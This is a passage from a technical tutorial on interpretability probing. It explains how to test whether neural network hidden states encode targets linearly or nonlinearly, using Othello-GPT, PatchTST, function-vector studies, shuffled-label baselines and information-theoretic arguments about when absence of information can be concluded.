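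| At chance | Above chance | The hidden states may encode the target nonlinearly | Test the gain, then check whether the probe is doing the computing |
| At chance | At chance | Neither probe detected the target | Check whether a real signal would have shown up |
| Above chance | At chance, or clearly below the linear score | The MLP probe has a fitting problem | Fix the MLP before drawing conclusions from it |

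The last row follows from what an MLP can represent. For any number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so two ReLU units can copy any linear probe exactly. If an MLP scores lower than the linear probe, training has failed to find a solution that the MLP can represent. The usual causes are too little data, weak regularisation or an unsuitable learning rate. Gurnee and Tegmark's MLP probe on headline dates, which scored lower than their linear probe, belongs in this row even though both probes may be far above chance.

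One remedy is to build the linear probe into the MLP:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b + w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1)$$

The last term then only has to learn what the linear part misses. If the researcher starts $w$ and $b$ at the ridge solution and $w_2$ at zero, training begins at the linear probe's score. Early stopping can return to that starting point if the extra term does not help on the validation rows.

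*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses a similar design and classification to predict when adding a fixed direction to a model's hidden states will change its output. It classifies concepts as absent, present but not linearly accessible, or linearly accessible. The MLP has 512 hidden units and adds a learned correction to the hidden state. The model's own output layer then turns the corrected state into a predicted token. The "probe gap" is the difference between the MLP's score and the linear score.

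For prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", the best linear accuracy in the language model Gemma-2-2B was 28% and the best MLP accuracy was 100%. The linear score comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly to an intermediate hidden state, rather than from a trained linear probe. The lens measures only whether the answer already lies along the directions that the output layer uses. A trained linear probe might find the country along other directions, and the gap would then reflect misalignment with the output layer's directions rather than nonlinearity. Billa acknowledges that the lens does not measure general linear decodability, but still interprets a large gap as nonlinear encoding.

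Another concern is that the MLP has about 2.4 million weights but only 451 training prompts, 80% of the 564 geography prompts. To support a claim about nonlinear encoding, the comparison would need a ridge or logistic probe on the same split, along with shuffled-label scores for both probes.

### Testing the gain

Each probe's p-value compares that probe with its own chance level, not with the other probe. Finding that the MLP's p-value is below 0.05 and the linear probe's is above it is therefore not enough to conclude that the information is nonlinearly encoded.

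Suppose both probes have an R² of 0.01 on 200 test towns. When trained on shuffled labels, the linear probe makes predictions with 1% of the labels' variance. The MLP's predictions have only 0.25%, because early stopping keeps them closer to the mean. By the approximation for small test sets, the shuffled scores average −0.01 for the linear probe, with a standard deviation of 0.014, and −0.0025 for the MLP, with a standard deviation of 0.007. The p-values are then about 0.08 for the linear probe and 0.04 for the MLP, so only the MLP's result is significant at the 0.05 level, even though both probes have the same score.

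A direct test compares the probes' errors on the same test examples. For each group of related examples, such as a document, the researcher calculates

$$D_g = \text{mean over group } g \text{ of } \left[(y - \hat{y}_{\text{linear}})^2 - (y - \hat{y}_{\text{MLP}})^2\right]$$

A positive $D_g$ means the MLP predicted group $g$ better than the linear probe did. If the groups are the same size, the gain in R² is the average of $D_g$ divided by the variance of the test labels.

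For example, suppose the labels have a variance of 1 and the test set contains 40 documents. The linear probe's R² is 0.31 and the MLP's is 0.34, so $D_g$ averages 0.03. If $D_g$ has a standard deviation of 0.12 across documents, the standard error is 0.12/√40 = 0.019. The gain is 1.6 standard errors above zero, so it could easily be chance. With 160 documents and the same average gain and spread, it would be 3.2 standard errors above zero. Treating the tokens of each document as independent would usually make the standard error too small.

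The researcher can also get a p-value by randomly flipping the sign of each group's $D_g$ many times and counting how often the average is at least as high as the observed average. This assumes that the differences would be symmetric around zero if the two probes were equally good. Both versions of the test compare two particular fitted probes, so averaging the MLP's predictions over seeds first makes the result less dependent on one favorable seed.

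Even a real gain over ridge regression may not come from nonlinearity. Early stopping and ridge regression limit overfitting in different ways, and early stopping may work better on some data. Training the same MLP without the ReLU is a useful control, because this probe can represent only linear functions but has the same width, training method and stopping rule. If it improves on ridge regression as much as the MLP does, the gain comes from the training method.

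The second way to test the gain looks for structure in the linear probe's errors:

1. Fit the linear probe and calculate its residuals, the true labels minus its predictions. For the training rows, predict each part of the data with a probe fitted to the other parts.
2. Train the MLP probe to predict the residuals from the hidden states.
3. Score it on the test rows, where the residuals come from the linear probe fitted to the training rows.
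4. Shuffle the residuals, by group if the examples are grouped, and repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Compare the real score with the shuffled scores.

Without the separate fits in the first step, a linear probe with many coordinates could leave training residuals close to zero and nothing for the MLP to learn.

The two signs show what the test can recover. Let the target be $a + ab$ plus noise with a variance of 0.25, for a total variance of 2.25. The best linear probe recovers $a$ and has an R² of 1/2.25 = 0.44. Its residuals are $ab$ plus noise, and the best MLP explains 80% of their variance. The two probes together have an R² of

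$$1 - (1 - 0.44)(1 - 0.80) \approx 0.89$$

which is the ceiling for this target.

Ridge regression shrinks the weights, which can leave part of the linear signal in the residuals, where the MLP can read it. To check for this, the researcher fits a second linear probe to the residuals. If that probe also scores above chance, the residuals still contain linearly decodable information, and the MLP's score is not yet evidence of nonlinear encoding.

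Shuffling residuals also assumes that they are exchangeable. If the linear probe makes much larger errors for mountain towns than for coastal ones, shuffling removes this difference, and the p-value is only approximate. The paired comparison avoids this problem, but it may miss a gain that the residual test would find, because the MLP must relearn the linear part before it can improve on it.

### A feature planted on purpose

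With ordinary models, nobody knows in advance how the hidden states encode a feature. *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, from the AI safety course provider BlueDot, provided a case with a known answer. BlueDot trained a small network to predict eight yes-or-no features of short texts, such as whether a text mentions a food or is phrased as a question. At one layer, seven features had a linear representation and one did not. Entrants had to find the exception, explain its geometry and then train a network with an even stranger representation.

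The network starts from a frozen sentence encoder, and the probed layer represents each text as a vector of 64 numbers. One entrant fitted a logistic regression and an MLP with one hidden layer to these vectors. For seven features, both probes had an AUROC of at least 0.995. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the logistic regression scored 0.487 and the MLP 0.987. The network predicted all eight features accurately from this layer, so the layer had to contain the country information.

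The entrant then checked whether the country feature was a combination of two others, as $ab$ is of $a$ and $b$. For all 21 pairs of the remaining features, "and", "or" and "exactly one of the two" matched the country label at most 51.2% of the time. The encoding was closer to a square. Texts that mention a country had projections near zero on the food direction, while other texts had larger positive or negative projections. The sign of the projection indicated food, and its square alone predicted country with an AUROC of 0.976. The four combinations of food and country were almost equally common, so this arrangement was not a necessary result of the label frequencies.

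Another entrant described the same structure in two dimensions. Texts about countries lay near the centre of a plane and other texts lay further out, while the direction from the centre indicated food and sentiment. Moving texts within this plane showed that the network used the distance from the centre. Its answer about countries changed in 82% of cases when texts not about countries were moved towards the centre, and in 99% when texts about countries were moved outwards. The other seven predictions changed in about 1% of cases.

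The puzzle is an easy test for an MLP probe, because the layer has only 64 coordinates and the network was trained to predict the feature. The result also depends heavily on where the researcher probes. Just before the layer's ReLU, a linear probe could still read the country feature well, but nearly all of that signal was in 53 units whose values were almost always negative. The ReLU set those values to zero, which removed the linear encoding and left only the one based on distance.

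## When the MLP probe succeeds and the linear probe fails

If an MLP probe beats its shuffled baseline and a linear probe does not, researchers usually conclude that the hidden states encode the target nonlinearly. The argument runs as follows:

1. On unseen examples, the MLP probe scores higher than almost all of its refits on shuffled labels.
2. The probe receives nothing but the hidden states, so the hidden states carry information about the target.
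3. A linear probe on the same rows scores no higher than its own refits on shuffled labels.
4. The linear probe would have found a linear signal of this strength if there were one.
5. At least part of the information is therefore in a form that linear probes cannot recover.

The MLP probe can succeed only because information leaked between training and test rows, and the linear probe can fail only because its ridge penalty was poorly chosen. Even when both results are sound, they don't show whether the language model computed the target or the probe did.

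Suppose the hidden state at the end of a sentence encodes the tense of the first verb along one direction and the tense of the second along another. An MLP probe can then predict whether the two tenses match, even if the model never compared them, because the probe can compute the comparison itself.

In the extreme case, the probe does all the work. Let the hidden state be $h = f(x)$ for an input $x$, and let the target be $y = g(x)$. If different inputs always produce different hidden states, then

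$$y = g(f^{-1}(h))$$

A large enough probe with enough data can therefore predict anything that the input determines, even if the network only copies its input.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The colour of a tile can therefore depend on the whole game so far.

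In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with 512-coordinate hidden states, to continue lists of Othello moves. They gave it no rules and no pictures of the board. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. They also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that started with it. That network's error rate was still 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

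They then probed the hidden states for the board state. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes the nonlinear probe as 64 MLPs, each classifying one tile as black, white or empty. The table gives the error rates in percent for the network trained on random games and for an untrained network.

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, trained | MLP, untrained | MLP, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
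| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

Even the linear probes did much better than always guessing "empty", which gives an error rate of 47%. But a probe can achieve most of that improvement without decoding colour, because whether a tile is occupied is a linear function of the moves played. A probe that identified every occupied tile but guessed its colour at random would have an error rate of about 23.5%, half of the 47%. The linear probes on the trained network did only slightly better than that.

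The untrained network provides the main evidence that the MLP didn't work out the board by itself. Its hidden states also contain information about the moves, so if the MLP could calculate the board from that, it should have done well there too. But switching from a linear probe to an MLP lowered the error by at most 2.5 points on the untrained network, compared with 20.5 points at layer 7 of the trained one. This comparison also helps with a weakness in the data split. Li and colleagues split individual positions at random, so positions from one game could land in both the training and validation sets. The probes on the untrained network used the same split and gained little from it.

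Li and colleagues also checked whether the network used this information. They picked a tile, such as one with a white disc, and changed the hidden state $h$ by gradient descent until the probe classified the disc as black:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

Here $L$ is the probe's error against the altered board and α is the step size. The probe's weights stay fixed. Later layers partly undid the change, so Li and colleagues repeated it at five successive layers. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed.

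Over 1,000 cases, the average number of errors was 0.12 with the intervention and 2.68 without it. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network therefore used something very close to what the probe had found. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

### Mine and yours

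A few months later, Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, showed that a linear probe could recover the board when he labelled the squares mine, yours and empty instead of black, white and empty. "Mine" means the colour of the player about to move.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the accuracy of linear probes on these labels rises from 90.8% at layer 1 to 98.3% at layer 4 and 99.5% from layer 6 onward. At every layer, these probes made fewer errors than the MLPs that Li and colleagues trained on black and white, although small differences between the two studies could come from differences in their data. The paper also offers a reason for the encoding. To find the legal moves, a player only needs to know which discs are their own and which are the opponent's, so the same calculation works for both colours.

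Li and colleagues needed an MLP to read a tile's colour because colour is the product of ownership and turn. Let $m$ be +1 for my disc, −1 for yours and 0 for an empty tile, and let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then $mt$ is +1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty. An MLP needs only the two ReLU units that multiply two signs to compute this product, because $|m + t| - 1$ also equals $mt$ when $m$ is 0.

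This explanation requires the hidden states to also contain the turn. Baldwin checked this in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, using a network he retrained on 5 million games. His linear probes for ownership were more than 97% accurate in layers 5 to 8, and those for the next player were more than 99% accurate. A player with no legal move has to pass, so counting moves does not always reveal whose turn it is.

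Baldwin then reversed the turn by adding a single direction to the hidden state after layer 1. In his example, the network switched to the other player's legal moves, with two mistakes. Its representation of the board also changed over the next layers to fit the new turn, though imperfectly. This suggests that the network uses the turn to compute who owns each disc.

Editing ownership was just as simple. Nanda and Baldwin changed the network's predictions by adding a direction for a tile at one layer, without the repeated gradient descent of the original experiment. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) also reports accurate control through vector arithmetic. Some of Baldwin's edits had side effects. When he flipped the corner disc A1, the edit also flipped its neighbour B2, either because the network stores the two tiles along overlapping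 directions or because the probe had learned that neighbouring tiles tend to match.

The MLP probe showed that the hidden states determined the colour of every disc. The interventions based on it were also sound, because with the turn fixed, changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing its owner. But it was wrong to infer that the network's code was nonlinear, since the network encoded ownership and turn linearly. A nonlinear step was necessary only because the researchers labelled discs by colour rather than by owner.

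The untrained baseline could not rule out that the MLP had multiplied two signs, because only the trained network provided the sign for ownership. It did rule out a longer computation, in which the MLP calculated the board from a list of moves.

### Do language models store such products anyway?

The product $ab$ of two signs is, up to a negation, an exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Linear probes on Othello-GPT recovered both factors of such a product but little of the product itself.

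Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, argued that a large language model which linearly represents two features $a$ and $b$ will often also linearly represent their XOR, even where the model has no obvious use for it. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a forum post from January 2024, reports experiments intended to refute this claim, which had seemed absurd, but concludes that Shah was right.

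The post also gives a counting argument against extending the claim to combinations of many features. A set of 100 features has 4,950 pairs, which would roughly fit into a hidden state of 5,120 coordinates. But just 20 features have more than a million combinations of two or more. A model can't give each of these its own independent direction, so at most some XORs are linearly decodable.

One explanation is that models produce XORs by accident. If a single ReLU unit inside the language model receives both signs, then

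$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a + b + ab)$$

The unit's output contains the product. If the next hidden state also holds $a$ and $b$ along their own directions, a linear probe can subtract them and recover $ab$. The product can be present even if the model doesn't use it, and a network with random weights could produce it too. A probe's ability to detect the product depends on how strongly the unit responds and how much other content shares the unit's output direction.

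If a linear probe recovers $ab$, the product may be a side effect that no later layer uses. If only an MLP recovers it, the product is probably not strongly represented along any direction at that layer, but both factors may be linearly represented there. Othello-GPT is an example of this second result, so the claim about XORs cannot hold for every transformer and every pair of features.

The experiments also showed that chance accuracy can fall below 50%. Some probes for Llama-2-13B, trained on 80% of a set of true and false statements about cities, scored well below 50% on the rest. Suppose ten statements mention India, five of them true. If four true and two false ones go into the training set, one true and three false remain for testing. A probe that has learned to associate India with truth will get three of those four wrong. Shuffling labels within each such group would keep its balance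 of true and false statements and give a fair baseline.

### An MLP that computes the target itself

Transformers that forecast time series provide an unusually clear case in which the probe, not the network, computes the feature. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, studied PatchTST, which cuts a series into patches of 16 points and turns each patch $x$ into a hidden state $h = Wx + c$. At this embedding stage, the network has only taken weighted sums of the points.

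One target was volatility, meaning which quartile a patch's variance falls into. Variance is an average of squared deviations, so the linear embedding $W$ cannot have computed it. But $W$ loses no information about the 16 points, so an MLP probe can recover them and square the deviations.

Kim and Kim trained a linear probe and an MLP probe with 128 hidden units at the embedding and again after each part of the first layer. One of those parts is the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The table shows results on ETTm1, one of their data sets. Chance is 25% for the first three targets.

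| Target | Linear accuracy at embedding | Linear gain at feed-forward network | MLP accuracy at embedding | MLP gain at feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 38.9% | +34.5 points | 99.0% | −0.2 |
| Roughness (mean squared step) | 42.1% | +10.6 | 98.6% | −0.2 |
| Spectral entropy | 30.2% | +33.2 | 98.5% | −0.3 |
| Whether the patch rises | 99.6% | −0.2 | 100.0% | 0.0 |

Before the first layer, the network had computed none of the quantities in the first three rows. Even so, the results look like strong evidence of nonlinear encoding, because the MLP probe is almost perfect, the linear probe is much worse, and a probe for random labels never exceeded 26.4%. The variance is "nonlinearly encoded" here only in the sense that the raw data are present and it can be calculated from them.

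The linear probe is more informative about the network because it shows that volatility becomes linearly decodable mainly at the feed-forward network. This suits PatchTST, which produces its forecasts with a linear output layer. Kim and Kim also trained the network without attention, the component that passes information between tokens. Averaged over the three targets and eight data sets, the linear probe's gain over the first layer was 28.8 points without attention, compared with 26.7 for the full network. The feed-forward network can therefore convert the information to a linear form without attention.

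On another data set, ETTh1, the linear probe's gain for volatility at the feed-forward network was only 2.9 points, yet the MLP probe at the embedding reached 95.5%. The MLP probe's score was nearly the same whether the network later made much or little use of the patch's variance.

In PatchTST, the MLP probe's accuracy starts at its ceiling and stays there across layers, whereas in Othello-GPT the probe's error falls from 11.3% to 1.7% over seven layers. Othello-GPT's layers therefore supply something the probe could not compute on its own. Improving accuracy doesn't prove that the network computes the target, because attention also collects information from earlier tokens. The untrained Othello-GPT helps rule out this explanation, since its attention also mixes in earlier moves but the probe's error stays near 25%.

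### When the comparison is not with a linear probe

Function vectors are directions that make a language model perform a task. To get one for naming capitals, a researcher averages the hidden states for prompts that include worked examples and subtracts the average for prompts without them. Adding the difference to a new prompt's hidden state often makes the model answer with the capital. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested 12 such tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for 72 task-model combinations.

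Nadaf also applied the logit lens, the model's own output layer, to the hidden states at every layer and checked whether the correct answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. In 10 of the 72 combinations, the function vector worked but the logit lens found the answer in at most 10% of cases at any layer. Nadaf then trained MLP probes with 1,024 hidden units on prompts without function vectors, keeping the test inputs out of training. They recovered the answer in five of the ten:

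| Model and task | Logit lens | MLP probe | MLP probe minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, capital of a country | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, broader category of a word | 0.023 | 0.441 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, first letter | 0.047 | 0.493 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct, first letter | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct, capital of a country | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.11 |

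In the other five, no method recovered the answer, which raises the separate question of what a double failure means.

Nadaf's experiments do not establish the paper's conclusion that the five recovered answers were nonlinearly encoded. Like Billa's comparison, Nadaf's uses the logit lens in place of a trained linear probe. Nadaf describes the information in the first-letter result as lying "in a direction the unembedding cannot read", but a trained linear probe could read such a direction.

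Nadaf tried a tuned lens, which corrects the hidden state before applying the output layer. This version only rescales and shifts each coordinate separately, to make the hidden state resemble that of the final layer. It is not trained on the correct answers and cannot rotate one direction into another. It still raised the score for first letters in Llama Instruct from 0.047 to 0.128, just above Nadaf's threshold, so a linear correction recovers some of the answers for that task. The other four tasks still need a comparison with a trained linear probe.

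For every probe, Nadaf trained an identical control probe after randomly reassigning answers to inputs, and counted the answer as decodable only if the real probe scored at least 0.05 higher. Without this control, Nadaf would have reported six false positives on the task of naming an object's typical colour. The real probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88 in all six models, but the control probes scored between 0.88 and 0.99, because there are so few common colours that a list of ten contains the right one most of the time, whatever the object.

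Nadaf follows Hewitt and Liang in calling this a control task. But Nadaf's test inputs never occur in training, so memorised answers don't help at test time. The control is therefore just a single shuffled-label run, which doesn't show how much shuffled scores vary.

This matters little for Gemma's 0.57 but a lot for Mistral's 0.11. There are 90 countries, so about 18 are in the test set, and a difference of 0.11 corresponds to two of them. The probe was also fitted at 16 layers, so it had 16 chances to reach a high score. Another problem is that each country has its own capital, so a test country's answer will rarely be among the training labels, and a probe that learns its output weights from scratch cannot learn to produce a token that never appears as a training label. Some of its successes may come from test capitals that share a first token with a training capital.

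### More accurate but less selective

An MLP can also outperform a trained linear probe without giving good evidence of nonlinear encoding. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) compared the two probes across 25 language models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B, and six languages. The probes predicted each word's inflection (such as plural or past tense) and lexeme (the base form, such as "walk" for "walked").

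Linear probes for English inflection had an accuracy of 0.9 to 1.0 at every layer. MLPs with 64 hidden units followed the same pattern, and selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6. For lexemes, linear accuracy started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth, most steeply in Turkish, where it dropped from 0.95 to 0.25. The MLPs were slightly more accurate than the linear probes at most depths, but less selective.

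Li and Subramani's accuracy figures only weakly support their introduction's description of lexical identity as increasingly nonlinear in deeper layers. If deeper layers stored the same information nonlinearly, the linear probes' accuracy would fall while the MLPs' stayed high. Instead, both fell together, which looks more like the information is fading. In the abstract, they claim more cautiously that lexical identity weakens with depth.

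Selectivity can't resolve the question for this target, because the real task and the control task both consist of recognising "walked" and giving it a fixed label. A hidden state that identifies every word perfectly would make both tasks easy, so selectivity would be near zero. Li and Subramani find values close to zero and attribute them to surface correlations, but such a hidden state could produce the same result.

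The MLP is more flexible than the linear probe because it is nonlinear, but its size also restricts it. With thousands of lexemes, a linear probe can use thousands of different directions, while this MLP has to pass everything through 64 units. A small difference in accuracy between the two is therefore hard to attribute to nonlinearity.

### Finding out who did the computing

If the gap between a trained linear probe and an MLP probe is real, several further tests can show how much of the computation the MLP probe contributed.

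The simplest check is to shrink the MLP. If four hidden units do almost as well as 256, the probe adds only a little computation to what the hidden states already provide. If the score keeps climbing with width, the probe may be computing more of the answer itself or memorising repeated inputs. Even a small probe still adds some computation, as with colour in Othello, which needs two hidden units.

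She can also train the same MLP on the raw input, which for Othello would be a table of which tile each player chose at each move. The network calculates its hidden states from the input, so they cannot contain more information about the target than the input does, and an unlimited probe would never do better on them. If a small probe does much better on the hidden states, the network has done part of the computation. If it does equally well on both, as an MLP on PatchTST's patches probably would, its success is no evidence that the network computed anything. For long texts, no small MLP can process the whole input, so she has to train it on an untrained network's hidden states or on simple text features instead.

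If the target may be a product $ab$ and the researcher can guess $b$, such as whose turn it is or whether a sentence contains a negation, she can test this by fitting a separate linear probe to the examples with each value of $b$. The target equals $a$ where $b$ is +1 and $-a$ where $b$ is −1. If both probes succeed and their weights point in nearly opposite directions, the encoding is linear in $a$, and the MLP was only needed to change the sign. Nanda's linear probes on Othello-GPT worked in much the same way, because he trained them on every other move, so the same player was nearly always about to move. A researcher who tries many candidates for $b$ has to repeat the whole search on the shuffled labels.

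Interventions provide the strongest evidence if the researcher measures their effect on the model's output. Li and Subramani shifted hidden states from one inflection to another and checked the result with their own linear probe. As they acknowledge, this measures changes in the classifier's predictions, not in the text the model would produce. In Othello-GPT, altering the hidden states led to a specific new set of legal moves, which can be checked against the rules of the game without a probe. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because following an MLP probe's gradient can produce a small change that reverses the probe's prediction but barely affects anything that later layers use.

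## When both probes fail: what it takes to conclude absence

Hidden states may contain the target even when a linear probe and an MLP probe both score at chance. In Nadaf's experiments, there were five combinations of model and task in which neither the logit lens nor an MLP probe could decode an answer that the model still produced once Nadaf added a function vector. The conclusion a researcher can draw from a double failure depends on how she defines absence and on what her probes could have detected.

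### Zero mutual information

In the strictest sense, a target Y is absent from a hidden state H if the two are statistically independent. Mutual information measures how far they are from independence:

$$I(H;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{p(H,Y)}{p(H)\,p(Y)}\right]$$

The mutual information between the hidden state H and Y is zero exactly when the two are independent, and then no function of H predicts Y better than guessing. With the natural logarithm, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If H and Y are jointly normal and the best linear probe has a population R² of ρ², the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), so an R² of 0.02 corresponds to about 0.01 nats.

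A probe can show that the mutual information between hidden states and labels, I(H;Y), is above zero, but not that it is zero. For a categorical target, the entropy of the labels minus the probe's average log loss on new examples is a lower bound on I(H;Y), apart from sampling error. A failed probe gives a lower bound of about zero, which is compatible with any true value.

There is an upper bound too. The network computes H from the text X, so H cannot carry more information about Y than X does. This is the data-processing inequality. To prove it, write the information that X and H jointly carry about Y in two ways:

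$$I(X;Y) + I(H;Y \mid X) = I(X,H;Y) = I(H;Y) + I(X;Y \mid H)$$

The second term on the left is zero because X determines H. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(H;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). If H also determines X, that term is zero and I(H;Y) = I(X;Y).

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if a representation determines its sentence, it contains all the information the sentence does about any linguistic property. Asking whether it contains syntax therefore has a trivial answer.

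Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that transformers meet this condition. An injective map never sends two inputs to the same output. For a transformer built from smooth functions, the difference between two prompts' last-token hidden states is an analytic function of the weights, meaning a power series describes it locally. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialisation has zero probability of hitting. The proof extends this result to trained weights. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues also compared billions of prompt pairs in six language models and found no collisions.

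The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. A hidden state with 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, and specifying a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than hidden states, so some prompts must share the same state. Most probing experiments use far shorter texts, for which this limit doesn't force any two prompts to share a state.

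Under the strict definition, almost nothing that the visible text determines can be absent from a hidden state, even in an untrained network, so the definition is nearly useless for studying what a model represents.

### Usable information

The strict definition doesn't account for how hard information is to extract, as encryption shows. In a public-key system, the encrypted text and the public key together determine the message, so their mutual information with it is as high as possible. But no feasible computation recovers the message without the private key.

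Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore measure information relative to a family V of allowed predictors:

$$I_V(H \to Y) = \min_{f \in V} \text{loss without } H \; - \; \min_{f \in V} \text{loss with } H$$

Loss here means expected log loss. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with normal errors of fixed variance, usable information is proportional to the variance that the best linear probe explains. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. Decrypting a message creates usable information, as did PatchTST's feed-forward network when it made a patch's variance readable by linear probes.

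Lee and colleagues likewise define a linear representation relative to a set of predictors, requiring that some linear map have an expected loss within a chosen tolerance. A representation fails this definition only if every linear map would exceed that tolerance on unlimited data. A researcher who fits one map to a finite sample and gets a high loss has shown less than that.

Their survey includes an example of the gap. Researchers used a linear map to predict the hidden state of a relation's object from that of its subject. This worked for countries and their capitals, but not for companies and their chief executives. The models had learned both relations well, so the information was somewhere in the network even though this linear map did not recover it.

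To defend a claim that information is absent, researchers need to report the probe family, the amount of training data, and the smallest signal those probes would have detected.

### Targets that really are absent

Targets that are independent of the hidden states by construction make good negative controls, because a sound procedure should find no information about them. Examples include a label that the researcher assigns by coin flip after collecting the texts and the result of a lottery held after the model finished training.

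A subtler example is the one-time pad, which combines each bit of a message with a secret random bit, so that without the secret bits the encrypted text is independent of the message. Similarly, suppose a hidden state contains the product $ab$ of two signs but no other information about $a$ or $b$. If $b$ is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, independently of $a$, no probe can recover $a$.

In a causal transformer, the same labels can provide both a negative and a positive control. Suppose a researcher writes prompts of the form "The code is 7", with a random digit each time. Each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the hidden state at "is" has exactly zero mutual information with the digit and serves as the negative control. The hidden state at the digit serves as the positive control, because even a linear probe should read the digit easily there.

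A negative control also checks the permutation test itself. If the researcher repeats the experiment with 100 fresh sets of random digits, about five should give p-values below 0.05. If 20 do, the test has a flaw, such as a shuffle that breaks up related examples.

Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, used a control of this kind on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They swapped the subject and object in 1,280 short captions, turning "cat on mat" into "mat on cat", and trained a probe to tell originals from swapped versions. Both versions contain the same words, so a probe on word counts must score 0.500. A linear probe on CLIP's final layer scored 0.574, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.535 to 0.610. CLIP therefore keeps some information about word order, although part of the score may come from how plausible each caption is.

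### Planting a signal

A null result carries weight if the same procedure would have found a real signal. The probability of finding one of a given size is the procedure's power. A researcher can measure it by planting a target of known strength in her own hidden states:

1. Choose two features that linear probes read well, such as whether a text is a question and whether it is in English.
2. Take the two probes' predictions, multiply them, and rescale the product $q$ to mean 0 and variance 1.
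3. Build the target $y = \sqrt{r}\,q + \sqrt{1-r}\,\varepsilon$, where ε is random noise with variance 1. The highest possible R² is then r.
4. Run the linear and MLP probes on $y$ exactly as on the real target, including all tuning and shuffling.
5. Repeat with new noise many times, for r = 0.05 and r = 0.10, and count how often the MLP's p-value is below 0.05.

She uses the probes' predictions in step 2 because the hidden states determine them exactly. If she multiplied the true labels and each probe had an R² of 0.9, the hidden states would determine only about 81% of the product's variance, assuming independent errors. A target built with r = 0.10 would then have a ceiling near 0.08. She should also check that the linear probe scores at chance on $y$. If it scores above chance, the product has a linear part that she needs to remove first.

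Suppose the MLP detects the target in 96 of 100 runs when the signal's R² is 0.10, and in 41 of 100 when it is 0.05. If the MLP then finds no signal for the real labels, that is good evidence against a product-like signal with an R² of 0.10, but little evidence against one with an R² of 0.05.

Products of directions in which the hidden states vary widely are easier to find than products of directions in which they vary little, so the planted features should be about as prominent as the researcher expects the real ones to be. The form of the signal also matters, because an MLP that finds every product of two signs may still miss a product of five.

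A rough calculation shows that a product is harder to detect in higher dimensions. One search method multiplies the label by every pair of the p coordinates and averages over the n training examples, which gives a p × p table. With independent normal coordinates of unit variance, a planted product contributes eigenvalues of ±√r to this table, while noise alone produces eigenvalues up to about 2√(p/n). By a standard result on random matrices, the planted product is detectable only if r exceeds about p/n. For 1,600 training towns and 50 principal components, that limit is 0.03. With 768 coordinates it is about 0.48, and with 4,096 it is above 1, so this search would miss even a noiseless product. These numbers are not limits for a real probe, because an MLP searches differently and real hidden states vary mostly along fewer directions, but they are a reason to run the planted test at the full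 dimension and again after PCA.

### More data, more widths and an upper limit

Plotting the score against the number of training examples shows whether the probe has run out of signal or only out of data. For a least-squares probe with 768 coordinates and a linear signal with a population R² of 0.2, the formula for held-out R² gives the following curve:

| Training examples | R² with the signal | Chance level |
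|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.47 | −3.34 |
| 2,000 | −0.30 | −0.62 |
| 4,000 | 0.01 | −0.24 |
| 8,000 | 0.12 | −0.11 |
| 32,000 | 0.18 | −0.02 |

The middle column is still rising at 4,000 examples, but the chance level rises too, so the rise alone is not evidence of a signal. The gap between the two columns is the useful comparison. If the real and shuffled scores stay close as the data set grows eightfold, it becomes more plausible that the information is absent.

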